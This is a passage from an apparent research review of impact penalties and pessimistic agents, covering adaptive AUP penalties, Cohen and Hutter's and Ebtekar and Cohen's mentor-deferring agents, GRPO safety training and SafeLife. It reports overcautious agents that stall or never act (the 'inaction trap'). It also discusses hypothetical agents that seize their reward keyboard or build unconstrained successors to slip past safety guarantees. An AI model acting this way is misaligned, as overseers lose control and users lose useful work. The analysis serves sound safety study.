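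The theorem also assumes that the set of available plans is fixed. An agent that learns more or gains new tools may discover a plan that earns more reward for less measured impact than any it knew before. A previously safe λ may then be unsafe, so designers would have to return to the strict end of the range after every substantial upgrade.

### Adjusting λ after each loss

In the variant of AUP that Overman and Bayati built around weaker AI overseers, nobody has to know the right λ in advance. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a baseline action, such as deferring to a person. After the agent acts, the system receives a loss between 0, for no harm, and 1. The designers choose a target α for the average loss and a step size η, and the system applies this rule:

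new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

If η is 0.1 and α is 0.05, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one full loss, so λ stays level on average when one action in twenty causes a full loss and the rest are harmless.

The guarantee needs a value λ_safe such that the agent causes no loss whenever λ is at least λ_safe. Overman and Bayati prove that this value exists if there are finitely many situations and actions, the baseline action is always harmless, and the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it. Under these conditions, the agent always takes the baseline action when λ is high enough.

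Adding up the changes in λ over n actions gives

total loss = αn + (final λ − starting λ) / η

The final λ can't be more than one step above λ_safe, because above that value the agent causes no losses and λ doesn't rise. Dividing by n gives the bound, where λ₀ is the starting value:

average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

The second term shrinks towards zero as the agent takes more actions. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary, and the designers don't have to estimate the impact of a catastrophe. It is stronger than Turner's theorem in both respects, but it only limits how often harm occurs, while the theorem rules out catastrophes when its assumptions hold.

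How large λ must be depends on the overseers. Overman and Bayati show that λ_safe is at most B/κ, where B is the largest amount by which any action outscores the baseline on the agent's own goal, and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. If B is 0.8 and κ is 1, a λ of 0.8 is enough. If the overseers see almost no difference between some harmful action and the baseline, so that κ is 0.01, λ may have to reach 80. At that level the agent will also avoid harmless actions that look even slightly unusual. If the overseers see no difference, no λ can stop the agent from preferring the harmful action, which is an extreme version of the underrated catastrophe in the first example.

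### Results in two text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with human labels for 13 kinds of unethical act, such as stealing and deception. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games and scored each option for its likely reward. Five overseers, all using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the options for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the option with the fewest violations, and the loss counted violations beyond that minimum. Separate runs of Sonnet judged the violations. Each test run lasted 100 steps, with λ starting at 0 and η at 0.1. The table gives averages over ten test runs.

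| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates were close to their targets. They slightly exceeded the 5% target, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the loosest target removed about 40% of the violations without reducing the reward.

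The strict setting is less impressive when compared with the baseline. In *Pendragon Rising*, the agent with a 5% target earned 73% of the unrestrained agent's reward, but an agent that always took the baseline option earned 57%. The 5% agent kept about a third of the unrestrained agent's gain over the baseline in *Pendragon Rising* and about a quarter in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, where its gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

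A separate gridworld experiment compared this method of adjusting λ with keeping λ fixed. An agent crossed a grid inhabited by eight species, which were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row in winter, even though there was much less to harm. The adjusting agent visited 36 squares in the same winter world, while the fixed agent visited 19. Over longer runs, the two agents had nearly equal violation rates, but the adjusting agent earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed agent earned 62.

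The adjusting agent didn't do less harm overall, though. In the two 70-step examples that Overman and Bayati describe, it did less harm than the fixed agent in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19). The method controls whatever loss the designers choose, and this one recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, not how many.

### Why a limit on average loss allows catastrophe

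Suppose λ_safe is 0.8, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The second term in the bound is then (8 + 1)/n, which allows nine full losses on top of the target rate. These values are realistic, since λ peaked at 0.82 on average in *Hero of Kendrickstone* with the 5% target. Over 100 steps, the bound allows 14 full losses, five from the target and nine from the time λ needs to rise. That may be acceptable if each loss is a rude remark in a game, but not if each is the destruction of a city.

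Overman and Bayati give an example in which the losses really happen. The agent always faces the same two options, a harmless baseline and a harmful action that it scores higher by a fixed amount. With that amount at 0.8, the overseers' penalty for the harmful action at 1, and α at 0.05, the agent causes nine full losses in a row before λ passes 0.8.

The agent then takes the baseline action, and λ falls by 0.005 with each step. After twelve harmless steps, λ is below 0.8 again and the agent causes another full loss. From then on, it causes one every twenty steps. The rule is working as intended, because a 5% target permits that many losses.

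Starting at λ_safe avoids the first nine losses, but the rule then lowers λ until the agent causes a loss. Turner's procedure is similar, except that the designers stop relaxing the penalty when the agent becomes useful. If α is 0, λ never falls, so an agent that starts with λ high enough to force the baseline action would take that action forever.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and suggest combining it with checks on individual actions. Losses are capped at 1, so if a broken vase counts as 1, the destruction of a city can't count as more. Reserving 1 for the city would make the vase count as almost nothing and barely move λ. The rule also can't adjust λ after a disaster that leaves nobody to record the loss.

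Small losses could still give warning of large ones. If lowering λ makes the agent break vases well before it would cause a catastrophe, the broken vases will cause λ to rise again in time. This works when minor harms earn more reward per unit of impact than catastrophes do. In the example with four plans, the first harmful choice is a catastrophe, so no minor harm gives warning of it.

The method also needs a fallback that is safe in every situation. Deferring to a person is safe when someone is available, but a car in a bend has no safe fallback. Someone also has to score the losses correctly. If reports arrive up to 50 steps late, the bound allows 50 more full losses. Random scoring errors tend to cancel out, but a judge who consistently overlooks some of the harm can keep the average loss permanently above the target. The games used overseers and a judge that already had descriptions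 of unethical behaviour, so this version of the penalty isn't value-agnostic.

### Penalties during training

Overman and Bayati apply λ when the agent chooses an action, so a larger λ directly changes the choice. Developers can instead apply a penalty while training a language model, but making that penalty larger may have little effect. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ordinary office requests, such as changing or deleting data. In about one run in eight, a hidden hazard made it likely that carrying out the request directly would cause irreversible harm. The agent could check first, but each check slightly reduced its reward.

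They used GRPO, a common training algorithm that has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the share of hazardous runs in which the agent caused harm.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, penalty 8 times larger | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
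| GRPO, penalty grows while harm is above a limit | 99.1% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

A larger penalty has little effect because GRPO divides each group's scores by their spread. Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth causes harm and earns −10. After the division, the harmful attempt scores −2.65. If the penalty were eight times larger, at −80, the harmful attempt would still score −2.65. In groups where no hazard appears, attempts that checked first earn slightly less, so training discourages checking. An impact penalty could lose its effect in the same way if it were applied through GRPO.

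Dong and colleagues' method, TAP, gives much more weight to the worst attempts in each group. It reduced harm in all three models. The agents still completed at least 94% of the tasks in runs without a hazard, but they caused harm in more than half of the runs with one.

Training can also make an agent useless. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) found that when they penalised bad actions and gave no reward for finishing the task, the agent's success fell to zero in every run, which they call the "inaction trap". The same pressure towards inaction arises when a task is too hard for the agent to complete, because all its attempts then earn no reward for the outcome and differ only in their penalties. No penalty weight can make training favour a reasonable plan over doing nothing if the agent never finds that plan.

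Using both the penalty and a reward for success, Li and Shi reduced destructive and other forbidden commands from 3.7 to 0.7 per task in a test with real computer commands. The agent also issued about three times as many productive commands, so it hadn't become passive. It completed only about one task in ten, slightly fewer than without the penalty, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

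The penalty in this experiment applied to actions that a program could recognise as bad, so the designers had already specified much of what counts as bad, which a value-agnostic measure is supposed to make unnecessary. *BSO* (2026) also relies on such judgements, in the form of examples labelled safe or unsafe. It describes a test of eight penalty sizes, from 5 to 50, on a small language model. Low penalties barely made the model's answers safer, a penalty of about 30 made them safer without much loss of helpfulness, and results got worse from 40 upwards. The researchers could find the middle range by training a model at each setting and counting its unsafe answers, which isn't an option when the harm must not happen even once.

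## How the price of pessimism grows with the catastrophe to be excluded

A pessimistic agent has no penalty weight λ, but its designers still have to choose its level of pessimism, β. The safety theorem for the 2020 agent gives a rule for setting β.

### How close to 1 β has to be

Let w be the weight the agent gives the true world at the start, and let s be, as a fraction of w, the weight of the imaginary copy in which all reward ends once the catastrophe happens. Cohen and Hutter prove that

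probability that the agent causes the catastrophe before the mentor does ≤ (1 − β) / (s × w)

For the theorem to keep this probability below an accepted risk r, the designers need

1 − β ≤ r × s × w

If the copy's weight, s × w, is one in a million and the accepted risk is 1%, then 1 − β can be at most one in 100 million, so β must be at least 0.99999999.

A weight of one in a million is generous. If a model's weight halves with every extra bit of program, that weight corresponds to a program of about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text. If the copy took 1,000 bits to describe, β would need more than 300 nines after the decimal point.

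The requirement is easier to meet if the agent first practices under the mentor's control. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first N actions and treating the agent's beliefs at that point as its starting beliefs. Suppose w is one in 10,000 and s is one in 100. If practice raises w to a half, the copy's weight rises to 0.005, and β can be as low as 0.99995 at the same 1% risk.

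Practice can't raise s, though, because the copy and the true world predict the same observations until the catastrophe happens. If recognising the catastrophe adds 100 bits to the program, s is about 10⁻³⁰, and 1 − β has to stay below about 10⁻³² however long the mentor practises. Practice therefore stops the bits needed to describe the world from limiting β, but the extra bits needed to describe the catastrophe still limit it.

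### Whether an agent that cautious is useful

In the post announcing Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen expressed doubts about how useful the agent would be at a safe β. Cohen expected a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it started acting, and thought it might never become particularly superhuman.

Raising β sometimes requires only a few more observations. Suppose the agent considers just two world-models, one true and one false and frightening. They start with equal weight, and the false one assigns each observation half the probability the true one does. The agent can drop the false model after 7 observations if β is 0.99, and after 27 if β is 0.99999999. But observation never removes a model that differs from the true one only after some new event, so at a very high β the agent has to wait for the mentor to demonstrate a great many things.

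Shah took Cohen's admission to mean that the agent might always defer. The theorems rule out deferring forever, but they don't limit how long the agent might do so, so Shah could still be right for any period people would be willing to wait.

Cohen's more hopeful point was that a much lower β might prevent some of the worst behaviour. If the agent that might seize the keyboard used to type its rewards gives 10% weight to the explanation that rewards depend on its operators' satisfaction, any β of 0.9 or more is enough to stop it. A β this low works when a fairly likely world-model associates the danger with a loss, but it offers little protection against a catastrophe when only very unlikely ones do.

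### An imagined loss instead of a worst case

The Golden Handcuffs agent, which Ebtekar and Cohen introduced in April 2026, has no β. It averages over its world-models as an ordinary maximiser does, but some of those models include rewards as low as −L, even though true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent regularly receives high rewards, a new scheme could improve them only slightly but, under its world-models, could also bring a large loss.

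Suppose L is 1,000. A familiar plan is worth 0.85, and a new scheme is worth 0.95 if it is harmless. The scheme offers an extra 0.1, so a one-in-10,000 chance of a permanent loss is enough to make the agent reject it. If L is a million, a chance of one in 10 million is enough.

When the best available plan has an expected value of −1 or less, the agent hands control to a mentor for one step and then recalculates. If L is 1,000, this happens when every plan carries at least a 0.2% chance of a permanent loss.

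The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, to learn what its mentors can achieve. At step t, if it is otherwise free to act, it does this with probability 1/t^(1/3), and the mentor then stays in control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. Handovers become rarer only slowly. With γ at 0.99, a handover near step one million lasts about 230 steps and follows about 100 steps of independent action, so mentors still choose about 70% of the actions. Near step one trillion, they choose about 4%. Designers could use a different schedule, but Ebtekar and Cohen prove their performance theorem for this one.

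### How large the imagined loss has to be

Let E be the catastrophe. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can read the history, including the action the agent has just chosen, and report whether E has just happened. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent never causes E until one of its mentors has. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this one leaves no residual risk, provided the agent does its calculations exactly.

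The proof again uses imaginary copies. Every world the agent considers has one that matches it until E happens and then gives a reward of −L for ever. The copy needs K(E) extra bits to recognise E, plus a fixed number of bits to run the world and the recogniser side by side. When E has just happened for the first time, the agent must therefore give a permanent loss a probability p of at least 1/2^(K(E) + overhead). The value of its position is then at most

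1 − (L + 1) × p

If L is large enough, this is −1 or less, so an action that causes E is never worth more than −1. The agent either takes a better action or hands over to a mentor.

Every world-model has such a copy, so the calculation doesn't depend on the weight of the true world. The 2020 proof relied on a copy of the true world specifically, which is why its bound is worse when the true world is harder to describe.

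The constant C comes mainly from the fixed overhead. It is the same for every event but depends on the programming language, and Ebtekar and Cohen do not give its value. Designers who guess C too low lose the guarantee. If K(E) is 60 bits, the required L is about 10²¹ when C is 10 and about 10⁴⁸ when C is 100.

They also need an upper limit on K(E). Nobody can compute K(E) in general, but the length of any program that recognises the catastrophe is an upper limit. A program that detects one exact 13-character database command needs about 100 bits just to store the characters in the usual way. An image classifier with a million 8-bit parameters takes up 8 million bits, and the matching L would have about 2.4 million digits. The shortest program may be much shorter, because K(E) depends only on a program's length, not on how long it takes to run.

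### What each extra bit costs

Adding one bit to K(E) doubles the required L. It also doubles the limit on how often the agent defers for safety, which Ebtekar and Cohen prove is, on average,

number of safety deferrals ≤ L × ln(1/w) / (1 − γ)

where w is again the starting weight of the true world. Real rewards are never negative, so each one counts as evidence against the models that predict a loss. Ebtekar and Cohen show that this limits the agent's total doubt, added up over its whole life and discounted for distance in time, to ln(1/w) / (1 − γ). Each safety deferral uses up at least 1/L of that total. With L at 1,000, γ at 0.99 and w at 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is about 7 million deferrals.

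The performance theorem is more sensitive to L. At each step it compares the agent's value with that of the best mentor starting from the same position, and squares any shortfall. The leading terms in the bound on the total over T steps grow as L² × T^(2/3), so the bound on the average shrinks as

L² / T^(1/3)

If L doubles, L² quadruples. T^(1/3) must then quadruple to keep the average the same, so T must grow by a factor of 4³, or 64.

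| Extra bits in K(E) | Required L | Limit on safety deferrals | Steps until the bound guarantees the same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2 | × 2 | × 64 |
| 10 | × 1,024 | × 1,024 | × 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | × 1 million | × 1 million | × 10³⁶ |

With one mentor, L = 1,000 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the leading terms guarantee an average squared shortfall of 0.01 only after about 2 × 10³¹ steps.

These are upper bounds, and the agent may do far better. The proof allows for a shortfall of L + 1 from a single misjudgement, although the real shortfall can never exceed 1. In the same example, the bound is uninformative for about the first 2 × 10²⁵ steps. An agent that leaves every step to a good mentor also has no shortfall, so it may earn good rewards from the start.

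The theorem also doesn't measure damage already done. If the agent has ruined its prospects, the best mentor starting from the same position can't earn much reward either, so the agent's shortfall relative to that mentor is small.

### The least the mentors have to do

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety result also implies a minimum number of deferrals, and this grows almost as fast as L. It covers repeated events as well as new ones. The agent can itself cause an event E for the nth time only if

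n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K(E) + C)

Suppose the designers make L just large enough to exclude a certain catastrophe, and a program 10 bits shorter can recognise some harmless event. For this event the right-hand side is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the smallest n that satisfies the condition is 38, so mentors must do the harmless thing 37 times before the agent can do it once. If the program is 20 bits shorter, they must do it about 6,500 times.

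The same reasoning applies to the event "the agent or a mentor has just acted", which a very short program can recognise. It happens at every step, so its nth occurrence is step n. Until n satisfies the condition, the agent can't choose any action by itself. The unknown constant C cancels out, leaving only the difference in length between the two recognisers.

| Extra bits needed to recognise the catastrophe | Steps the mentors must take first | Time at one action per second |
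|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,500 | 2 hours |
| 30 | 2.4 million | 28 days |
| 40 | 1.2 billion | 38 years |
| 50 | 730 billion | 23,000 years |

The agent waits so long because it can't rule out that rewards will collapse at some particular step, such as step 1,000. A world in which this happens takes few bits to describe. As the number of good steps, n, grows, the probability of an immediate collapse falls only slightly faster than 1/n. An agent that imagines an enormous loss therefore has to see an enormous number of good steps before it will act.

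Fifty bits is about six characters of text. If a catastrophe takes even a sentence to describe, the exact agent would leave every action to its mentors for longer than anyone could wait. Shah feared this outcome for the 2020 agent. Records of mentors' past work might supply some of the steps, but each further bit nearly doubles the number of steps needed. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether designers can tune the trade-off to suit real tasks. The table suggests that they can't for the exact agent, except with catastrophes that are very simple to recognise. A practical approximation might start acting much sooner, but only by giving less weight to some of these imagined collapses, and the safety proof depends on collapses of this kind.

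Stronger assumptions can avoid this problem. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The goal in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* is therefore to limit the total extra risk over the whole run, not the average. How often the agent asks depends on how varied the situations are and how hard the mentor's policy is to learn, rather than on how many bits it takes to describe the catastrophe. However, the agent's rule requires a measure of how similar situations are.

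### Problems that a larger L does not solve

No program can carry out the Golden Handcuffs agent's calculations exactly. Limiting the agent to catastrophes that a program can recognise quickly would help, but Ebtekar and Cohen expect the agent would still be very slow. They hope that neural networks can approximate its predictions.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) analyses how such an approximation affects the handover rule. If the model's probability for any event can be wrong by up to b, its estimate of a plan's value can be wrong by up to (L + 1) × b. Designers can allow for this by raising the threshold of −1 by the same amount, so that the agent hands over whenever the exact agent would. But with L at 1,000 and b at 0.002, the new threshold is just above 1, the most any plan can be worth, so the agent never acts. With L at a million, b has to be below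 about two in a million for the agent to act at all. Suwandi notes that this does not show a larger L makes the agent less safe, because L also changes the plans the agent chooses.

A model that is accurate on average may also be much less accurate in rare situations. If a situation comes up in one training run out of 10,000, the model's error there, measured in bits, can be 10,000 times its average error per run. Even an agent that defers at the right moments can choose a bad action when it doesn't defer. In Suwandi's example, an exact planner and an approximate one both decide not to defer, and the approximate one then takes an action that fails in a world where the exact planner's action succeeds.

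The two guarantees also conflict when designers choose mentors. The performance theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, but the safety guarantee for an event no longer holds once any mentor causes that event. Adding a brilliant but reckless mentor could therefore improve the agent's results while removing the safety guarantee for any event that mentor causes. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more adventurous mentors could allow more of the good kinds of novelty, if formal verification can establish that they are safe.

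That would be hard to establish, because the agent calls on its mentors when the situation is strangest. If it has several mentors, the safety rule lets it hand control to any of them without checking which is competent in the new situation.

The agent normally plans as if no mentor will ever take over, which gives it little reason to resist a handover. But it might build a successor that doesn't plan this way. The safety theorem excludes this only if no mentor ever builds such a successor and L is large enough for the program that recognises when one is being built. Mentors who write software routinely build autonomous programs, so the recogniser has to distinguish a dangerous successor from an ordinary program. Each bit it needs to make that distinction doubles the required L.

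## Whether the protection survives in trained AI systems

The safety proofs describe agents that calculate exactly, and most tests of impact penalties used tiny simulated worlds. The AI systems people use are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting millions or billions of numbers to make rewarded behaviour more likely. A network can only approximate the ideal agent's beliefs, and those beliefs may leave out the true world. The network may also end up pursuing something other than the reward its developers trained it with.

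### Approximate beliefs and missing worlds

A pessimistic agent updates the weight of each of its world-models after every observation. Suppose its models are all the 100-bit programs, each about as long as twelve characters of text. There are about 10³⁰ of them, so a computer that updated a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to process one observation.

Practical systems therefore use one network or a handful. An agent with five networks can still plan for the worst of their predictions, but β loses its original meaning because nobody knows what share of the plausible worlds the five cover. The networks may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each has a 10% chance of missing a certain danger. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. If they always miss it together, because their shared training data never included it, the chance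 is still 10%.

The proofs for the pessimistic and Golden Handcuffs agents also require the true world to be among the agent's models. Otherwise, an agent can become certain of something false. Suppose an agent considers only two models of a fair coin, one in which it lands heads 60% of the time and one in which it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80, which puts the odds at about 10¹⁴ to 1 in favour of one model. Even with β at 0.99999999, a pessimistic agent would by then consider only that model, which is wrong.

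### Turner's later argument about reward

The formulas for AUP describe an agent whose goal is to maximise its reward minus the penalty. In 2022, Turner argued that this description doesn't fit networks trained by the most common reinforcement learning methods, in which the network learns what to do in each situation without calculating the reward of every plan. Reward strengthens whatever calculations led to the rewarded action, so the network won't necessarily come to have reward as its goal.

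Turner compares this to a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward signal in the brain, which reinforces thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". The person usually ends up liking pizza and their friends' company, and seldom cares mainly about the signal.

The same reasoning applies to a penalty. Suppose developers penalise a cleaning robot for breaking vases, and every vase in the training offices stands on the floor. The robot might learn to avoid breaking things, or it might learn only to steer around tall objects. Both habits earn the same reward in training, but the second may not protect a vase on a shelf the robot has to dust. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, wouldn't help, because a robot with either habit never incurs the penalty in training.

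Turner's view is disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by Gwern, a writer on AI, that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do produce agents that aim for reward, and asks for proofs or experiments showing when this happens. Turner has also become less confident. Language models have already learned what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about getting it. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't by itself produce a system that cares mainly about the reward signal.

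The argument undermines much of Turner's earlier work. The theorems on power describe policies that are optimal for a reward function, and Turner now worries that they mislead people about what trained systems will do. The own-goal version of AUP is especially vulnerable. It was meant to be hard to cheat because it measured the agent's ability to achieve its real goal. If a network is pursuing a goal other than the stated reward, it could gain power to achieve that goal without becoming better able to earn the reward.

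However, some of the dangers, like the safeguards, depend on the agent searching for plans that raise its reward. In Armstrong's example, an agent builds a second agent because it is searching for any plan that raises its penalised reward. A network that has only learned cautious habits may never search for such a plan. Experiments are therefore needed to show how a trained agent behaves, because the reward formula alone doesn't determine it.

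Designers can avoid part of the problem by applying the penalty when the agent acts, as Overman and Bayati did in their text games. This affects the agent's choice whatever objective the network has learned, although the penalty still depends on other networks' estimates of harm.

In 2024, Turner wrote that the work on low impact had not yet mattered for advanced AI. Turner suggested that AUP might one day help train language-model agents to check with people before doing anything drastic, but that simply asking the agents to check might be enough.

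### AUP in larger worlds

SafeLife is a set of simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Its designers, Wainwright and Eckersley, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that impact measures such as AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife's worlds have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds, and a small disturbance can spread chaotically.

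In 2020, Turner and colleagues trained agents on four SafeLife tasks. They rewarded the agents for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red cells. The worlds also contained patterns of green cells, which did not affect the reward. They measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the agent had never interfered.

The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. A second network then trained for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation. Finally, the agent trained on its task for 3.9 million steps, during which λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the result with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

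| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task, and in two of them the agent also earned more reward. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must make an agent worse at its task. Turner and colleagues replied that this doesn't have to be true of trained agents, even if it is true of perfect ones. The agent learned faster once the penalty began, so they suspected that the penalty also happened to guide it towards good strategies.

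The results are less consistent than they appear in the table. In a separate set of runs on the first task with the same settings, just over half of the side effects remained, compared with 28% in the main experiment. A simpler penalty, which counted the cells that differed from their starting state, protected green cells better than AUP in the second and third tasks, although its agents earned less reward. It failed in the fourth task, where cells change by themselves, and its agent usually earned no reward.

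The choice of auxiliary goal also mattered. When the researchers replaced the learned number with a random combination of what the agent saw, the penalty worked well in the fourth task but only slightly reduced side effects in the others. This weakens the case for using arbitrary goals. In a small gridworld, an agent can calculate exactly how achievable a random goal is, but in SafeLife a network has to learn this and can't do so well for every goal.

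The main experiment trained and tested agents on the same eight levels. In other runs, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels but stayed below those of the agent without a penalty. λ again had an upper limit. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

SafeLife provides good evidence that a penalty can change what a network learns in a complicated world, but little evidence about catastrophes, because between a quarter and three-quarters of the side effects remained. Turner and colleagues also warn that AUP affects only the policy the agent ends up with, so the agent can still make harmful mistakes during training.

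### Pessimism in language models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like each answer. If the language model optimises that prediction too hard, it finds answers that the reward model overrates. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and gave each answer the lowest of their scores. They used a much larger model in place of human judgement, so they could tell when the predicted scores diverged from the scores that model gave.

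"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested a cautious method that scores each answer with several reward models and uses the lowest score. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one that ranked highest by this measure, the method almost eliminated the harm from over-optimisation and improved the intended score by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, it reduced the harm, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it without lowering performance. The benefits remained when the researchers corrupted a quarter of the training labels.

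Pessimism can therefore help trained networks even though nobody can calculate exact beliefs. But it relies on disagreement between reward models. If one overrates a bad answer and another doesn't, using the lower score corrects the error. If the people who labelled the data consistently preferred a persuasive lie, though, every reward model may rate it highly, in which case using the lowest score won't correct the error.

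Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, found a different kind of pessimism in existing training methods. Generating answers is slow, so developers often train a model on answers from an older version of itself. Some recent methods do this without correcting for the age of the answers. Sakhi and colleagues show that these methods aim to change each answer's probability by a factor ρ that satisfies

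log ρ + τρ = A / c

Here A measures how much better the answer scored than other answers to the same question, and c is how strongly the method keeps the model close to the older version. The number τ depends on how the developers calculate A.

When τ is 0, ρ equals e^(A/c), so an answer with an A/c of 5 becomes about 148 times as likely. When τ is 1, the same answer becomes only 3.7 times as likely, so a few lucky answers can't dominate training. When τ is negative, the method is even more aggressive than the exponential rule. Sakhi and colleagues prove that one published method has this last problem in theory, and that its developers had avoided it in practice by adjusting an extra setting. They fix the problem by subtracting the group's average from each answer's reward and adding c, which guarantees that τ is at least 1.

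They tested the fix on Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, using mathematics problems. With weak regularisation (a small c), the older method's answers lost their variety and its accuracy fell, while the new method kept improving. The new method was also more stable when the answers came from a version of the model up to 256 updates old.

This kind of pessimism resembles a quantilizer's limit on how much more likely an action can become, except that ρ has no fixed maximum. This pessimism also has a much narrower purpose. The experiments measured accuracy and variety, not harm, and a dangerous answer that scores well still becomes more likely.

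### Teaching agents to follow rules

Dong and colleagues found that larger penalties barely reduced harm when they trained language-model agents. Li and Shi had more success, but only after they gave the agent reasons to keep working. When they trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to prove mathematical theorems and penalised each invalid step, it fell into the inaction trap, in which an agent trained only on penalties stops trying.

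Adding a credit for making progress still didn't make training reliable. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the third ended with perfect success. Agents that received the credit without the penalty learned successfully in every run.

Li and Shi's recipe has four parts:

- Penalise specific bad actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress.
- Keep a reward for finishing the task as the main reason to act.
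- Give credit for the correct alternative to each forbidden action.
- Show the agent a few examples of correct behaviour early in training, and make sure it can't earn the credit by cheating.

The researchers also phase out the penalties and credits once the agent reliably follows the rules. In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on success broke the rules in almost every attempt. Agents trained with the full method broke no rules in nearly all attempts, and their success rate remained high. Results were similar for models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. When the researchers left out the credits and examples, the agents no longer reliably completed tasks without breaking the rules.

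The examples were essential in a task where an agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but left the file unchanged. Every method based on reward alone failed because the agent never happened to read the access file, so reward could not reinforce that step. After a single demonstration, the agent learned to do the task perfectly.

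The same limitation affects penalties for catastrophes. Training can discourage an action only if the agent tries it or something similar. Destructive commands come up often in Li and Shi's tests, and a test computer can recover from them. But developers can't let an agent cause a real catastrophe in order to penalise it. They have to rely on simulations or on penalties for smaller accidents, and hope that the agent learns to avoid real catastrophes too.

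Li and Shi also tested general rules in an airline customer-service task. The rules, such as confirming before making a call, had little to do with what the customer needed. The agent could obey them most easily by never making a risky call, and it soon stopped doing useful work. Rules based on the airline's own procedures avoided this problem but didn't improve average performance over training on success alone. This is a bad sign for impact penalties, which are also general rules, designed without regard to the task.

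Agents also did worse when a language model replaced the program that checks the rules. In a customer-service test, Li and Shi had a copy of the agent judge the agent's conduct. The judge caught every violation but had a false-positive rate of about 6%. Agents trained on its judgements committed 0.94 violations per attempt and never completed the task. Agents trained with the program committed 0.38 and completed the task a third of the time on average, with large differences between runs. Li and Shi attribute the worse results to the judge's false positives. An impact measure that has to learn what counts as a large effect could fail in the same way.

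### Penalising harm to individual patients

A penalty can keep a mathematical guarantee after training if the learning problem is simple enough. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) study treatments that help people on average but harm some of them. In their example, operating on all four patients at two stages produces a total benefit of 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Operating only at the first stage reduces the benefit to 29 and halves the rate of harm.

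Their method subtracts a penalty from the outcome of each treatment. The penalty is proportional to the probability that the treatment turns out worse for the patient than a baseline treatment. They tested the method on 60-month records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. The table gives the results under one of their assumptions about how a patient's responses to different treatments are related.

| Penalty weight | Average outcome | Estimated rate of harm |
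|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

The largest penalty removed about three-quarters of the harm and lowered the average outcome by 16%. Even with that penalty, the learned policy had a better average outcome than the treatments in the records, which averaged 3.35 and had an estimated harm rate of 38.3%.
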